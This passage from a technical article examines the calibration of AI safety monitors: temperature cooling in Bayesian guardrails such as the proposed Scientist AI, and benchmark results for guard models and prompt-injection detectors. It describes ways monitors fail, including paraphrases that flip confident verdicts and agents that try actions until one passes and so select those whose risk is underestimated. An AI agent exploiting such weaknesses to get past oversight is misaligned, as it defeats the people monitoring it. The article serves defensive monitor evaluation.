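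By Ville's inequality, a supermartingale that starts at 1 and is never negative has a probability of at most 1/c of ever reaching c. If the two theories start out equally probable, the rival's odds against the true theory start at 1, and the true theory's probability falls below 0.5% when those odds pass 199. At T = 1, the chance that this ever happens is at most 1/199, or 0.5%. The general bound by Bengio and colleagues gives a slightly looser 1%. At T = 1/2, cooled odds of 199 correspond to ordinary odds of only 14.1, so the bound rises to 7.1%. At T = 0.1, it is 59%.

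The actual probabilities in the coin example are fairly close to these upper limits. At T = 1, ten heads in a row at the start push the probability assigned to the truth below 0.5%, which happens once in 1,024 runs. At T = 1/2, five heads are enough, which happens once in 32 runs. Including all other sequences with the same effect, the total probability is about 0.4% at T = 1 and 5% at T = 1/2.

A developer could lower α to compensate for the cooling, but with two theories, the α that restores the guarantee also restores the original set, so the cooling has no net effect. The first result, for independent observations, still holds under cooling if there are finitely many theories, because it only describes what happens eventually, but a monitor has to work before then.

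### The Scientist AI guardrail

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), a later paper from the same research programme, describes how such a monitor might be built. The proposed Scientist AI is a predictor that learns to approximate the Bayesian posterior over natural-language statements. Its training data distinguish the fact that someone made a claim from the claim itself, so that the predictor can estimate whether a claim is true instead of imitating what people say. Training never uses the consequences of the predictor's answers as a signal. Separate software uses the predictor as a guardrail. It compares the odds of harm if it releases an output with the odds if it abstains, and withholds the output when the logarithm of the ratio of these odds exceeds a threshold.

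Log-odds are sensitive to small probabilities. Suppose the probability of harm is 0.1% if the system abstains, and the guardrail withholds an output when acting raises the log-odds of harm by more than 3. With the two theories above, acting raises them by 4.1 at T = 1, so the guardrail withholds the output. At T = 1/2, acting raises them by 2.8, so the guardrail allows the output.

The central theorem concerns predictors that would be dangerous even behind the guardrail. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries. Bengio and colleagues argue that these predictors are rare among all possible ones and that nothing in the training favours them. Under these assumptions, training is unlikely to produce one.

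The theorem measures danger relative to the Bayesian posterior, not the truth. It does not cover errors caused by too little data or computation, or deliberate misuse. Cooling would also lower the estimated risk in every query where the less probable theories are the ones that predict harm. These underestimates would be coordinated even though no hidden goal produced them. The argument that such patterns are rare would no longer apply if the developer had chosen a cooled posterior as the target. The proposal is still theoretical, and it specifies what the data preparation step must achieve but gives no algorithm for it.

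### Guard models in use

Developers already run simpler monitors, usually called guard models or moderators, which label a text as safe or unsafe. The studies that follow changed only the output temperature, which rescales a trained classifier's probabilities, and not the temperature of a posterior over weights.

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) gave six general-purpose language models about 1,400 texts from seven safety benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful, and asked the models whether to flag each one. Hu measured confidence as the probability of the chosen answer's token.

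| Model | False alarms | Missed harm | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.126 | 1.53 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.168 | 1.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 0.195 | 2.44 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 0.197 | 1.26 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.127 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.368 | 1.42 |

All six models were overconfident, and all had a worse NLL than the 0.69 a forecaster would get by always predicting 50%. Even Qwen2.5-32B did, although it was right 86% of the time. OLMo had nearly the lowest ECE but missed more than half of the harmful texts.

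Temperature scaling used temperatures from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama and reduced the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It did not change any decision or the ranking of texts by confidence. That ranking determines how much human review can help, so no output temperature can improve the results of review. When reviewers took over the half of the texts on which a model was least confident, the error rate on the rest fell from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma but was still 24.7% for OLMo.

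Temperature scaling left the decisions unchanged only because the models flagged a text when its probability of harm passed 50%. At other thresholds, it can change decisions. At T = 9, a 1% probability of harm rises to 38%, so a monitor that blocks at 10% would block the text. The fitted temperature is also suited to the mix of texts used to fit it. If half of those texts are harmful but only 1% of texts in deployment are, a calibrated 90% should become about 8%. Temperature scaling can't make this correction, because it multiplies the log-odds by a constant, while the correction requires adding one.

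Specialised guard models were better calibrated on average in Hu's comparison and raised fewer false alarms, though some missed a great deal of harm outside the categories they were designed for. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, compared thirteen such models, including their own LLaDA-Guard. An ordinary guard predicts the word "safe" or "unsafe" after reading a text. LLaDA-Guard hides parts of the text and compares how well it can reconstruct them on the assumption that the text is safe and on the assumption that it is unsafe. These are averages over seven datasets:

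| Guard model | ECE | Brier | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.088 | 0.085 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.095 | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 0.118 | 0.108 | 0.35 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.127 | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.138 | 0.113 | 0.48 |

Granite Guardian and Llama Guard 4 have similar ECE and Brier scores, but Llama Guard 4's NLL is almost five times as high, probably because it made a small number of errors with confidence very close to 100%. Lek and colleagues therefore also counted errors made with more than 90% confidence. LLaDA-Guard made few, while Qwen3Guard, which was the best at ranking unsafe texts above safe ones, made substantially more.

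### Good calibration on the wrong data

Temperature scaling can improve calibration on familiar inputs without fixing a high false-positive rate on others. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested detectors of prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a language model's instructions. For their two fine-tuned neural detectors, the fitted temperatures were about 2.0 and 1.8, and scaling roughly halved an already small ECE, from 0.011 to 0.005. The detectors also flagged 38% and 47% of a set of harmless prompts that discuss security or resemble instructions, and scaling changed neither rate.

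Shire and Kim conclude that calibration does not explain the false alarms. The unchanged false-alarm rate alone would not show this, since no temperature can move a score across 50%. Their stronger evidence is that one detector gave 32% of the harmless prompts an attack probability of at least 90%. Its probabilities are badly wrong on those prompts, and its ECE of 0.005 does not reflect this because it was measured on ordinary test data.

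When attacks are rarer, a larger share of alarms is false. At the chosen threshold, 89% of the better detector's alarms were correct when one input in ten was an attack. If one input in a thousand were an attack, only 7% would be correct, or about 13 false alarms for each attack caught.

A change of format can also greatly worsen calibration. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested guard models on logs of agents' actions and on policies that the user supplies with the text. A small Qwen3Guard model had an ECE below 10 percentage points on ordinary prompts and responses, but 40 to 49 points in the new formats. They retrained it on 1,000 cases, each rewritten in several formats, and compared ways of calibrating the retrained model. For temperature scaling, they fitted the temperature on validation data from the training formats.

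| ECE in percentage points | Agent logs | Policy violations | User-defined policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 26.4 | 38.1 | 25.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 22.4 | 20.7 | 12.3 |
| Calibration during training | 7.9 | 10.0 | 5.9 |

The method in the last row compares the model's confidence on one version of a case with the average probability it gives the correct label on the other versions. It penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence. A single temperature can't account for differences in the model's predictions across versions of a case, because it adjusts all cases with the same score in the same way. But the heavier penalty applies to overconfidence in either label, so it doesn't specifically protect against underestimating harm.

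Rewording a response can reverse a guard model's confident verdict. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) describes a guard model that rated the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" 98% safe but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" 41% safe. Of the responses that six guard models confidently called unsafe, between 36% and 75% had at least one paraphrase that the same model called safe. Fewer than 1% of the responses they confidently called safe had a paraphrase that the same model called unsafe. Training the models to give all paraphrases similar scores reduced ECE by up to 40%, although the training did not target calibration.

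### The missing experiment

No published work appears to have tested a guard model with a tempered posterior over its weights. Most guard models use a single weight setting, as a posterior at T = 0 would, so the practical question for them is whether to raise T above 0 rather than lower it from 1. Their overconfidence is consistent with averaging over weights being helpful, but it could have other causes, including reinforcement learning in the underlying language model.

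The closest evidence comes from image classifiers, where Pitas and Arbel found that improving calibration with a warmer posterior usually lowered accuracy. Output scaling doesn't lower accuracy, so it is the obvious baseline. A weight posterior would be worth its extra computation if it gave higher probabilities of harm to the unfamiliar inputs that a single network wrongly passes. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues calibrated fine-tuned language models with a Laplace approximation over LoRA weights, which is small enough to test this on a guard model.

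### What a developer should measure

Scores that average over all inputs can hide the effect of cooling. If the posterior at T = 1 is right, 59 of 1,000 actions like the one in the two-theory example cause harm.

| | T = 1 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated probability of harm | 5.9% | 1.0% |
| Accuracy | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| NLL on the 59 harmful actions | 2.83 | 4.61 |
| NLL on the 941 harmless actions | 0.061 | 0.010 |
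| NLL on all 1,000 | 0.224 | 0.281 |

Cooling improves the score on the harmless actions and makes it much worse on the harmful ones. If these actions are part of a test set with 99,000 others that both monitors score perfectly, cooling adds only 0.05 percentage points to the ECE. A developer should therefore report the NLL separately for harmful and harmless cases. Both figures are needed because a monitor that always predicts harm would have a perfect score on the harmful cases.

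Hu reports an ECE of 0.030 on harmful texts for Llama and 0.310 for OLMo, which shows that OLMo is the model that confidently misses harm. But even perfectly calibrated probabilities would not bring this number to zero. If a monitor assigns a 10% probability of harm to each text in a group and 10% of them are harmful, it is calibrated, yet it was 90% confident and wrong on every harmful text. ECE on harmful texts is therefore useful for comparing monitors on the same texts, but not as a target.

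Calibration matters most near the operating threshold. *Calibrating Where It Matters* (2024) proposes fitting the temperature only on cases near the possible decision boundaries. For a classifier with two classes, these are the cases with a predicted probability below 50%, and the set stays the same as T changes. A developer can test a monitor in a similar way, by labeling cases that scored just below the threshold and counting how many were harmful. With a 2% threshold, ruling out a 2% rate of harm with 95% confidence takes 149 harmless cases in a row, so the 20 harmless actions in the first example were far too few.

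The temperature and threshold should be fixed before testing. The test data should include new formats, paraphrases, deliberate attacks, and actions that an agent chose while the monitor was running. An agent that tries actions until one passes will tend to select those whose risk the monitor underestimates. A monitor can therefore be calibrated on everything the agent proposes and still be overconfident about the actions it lets through.
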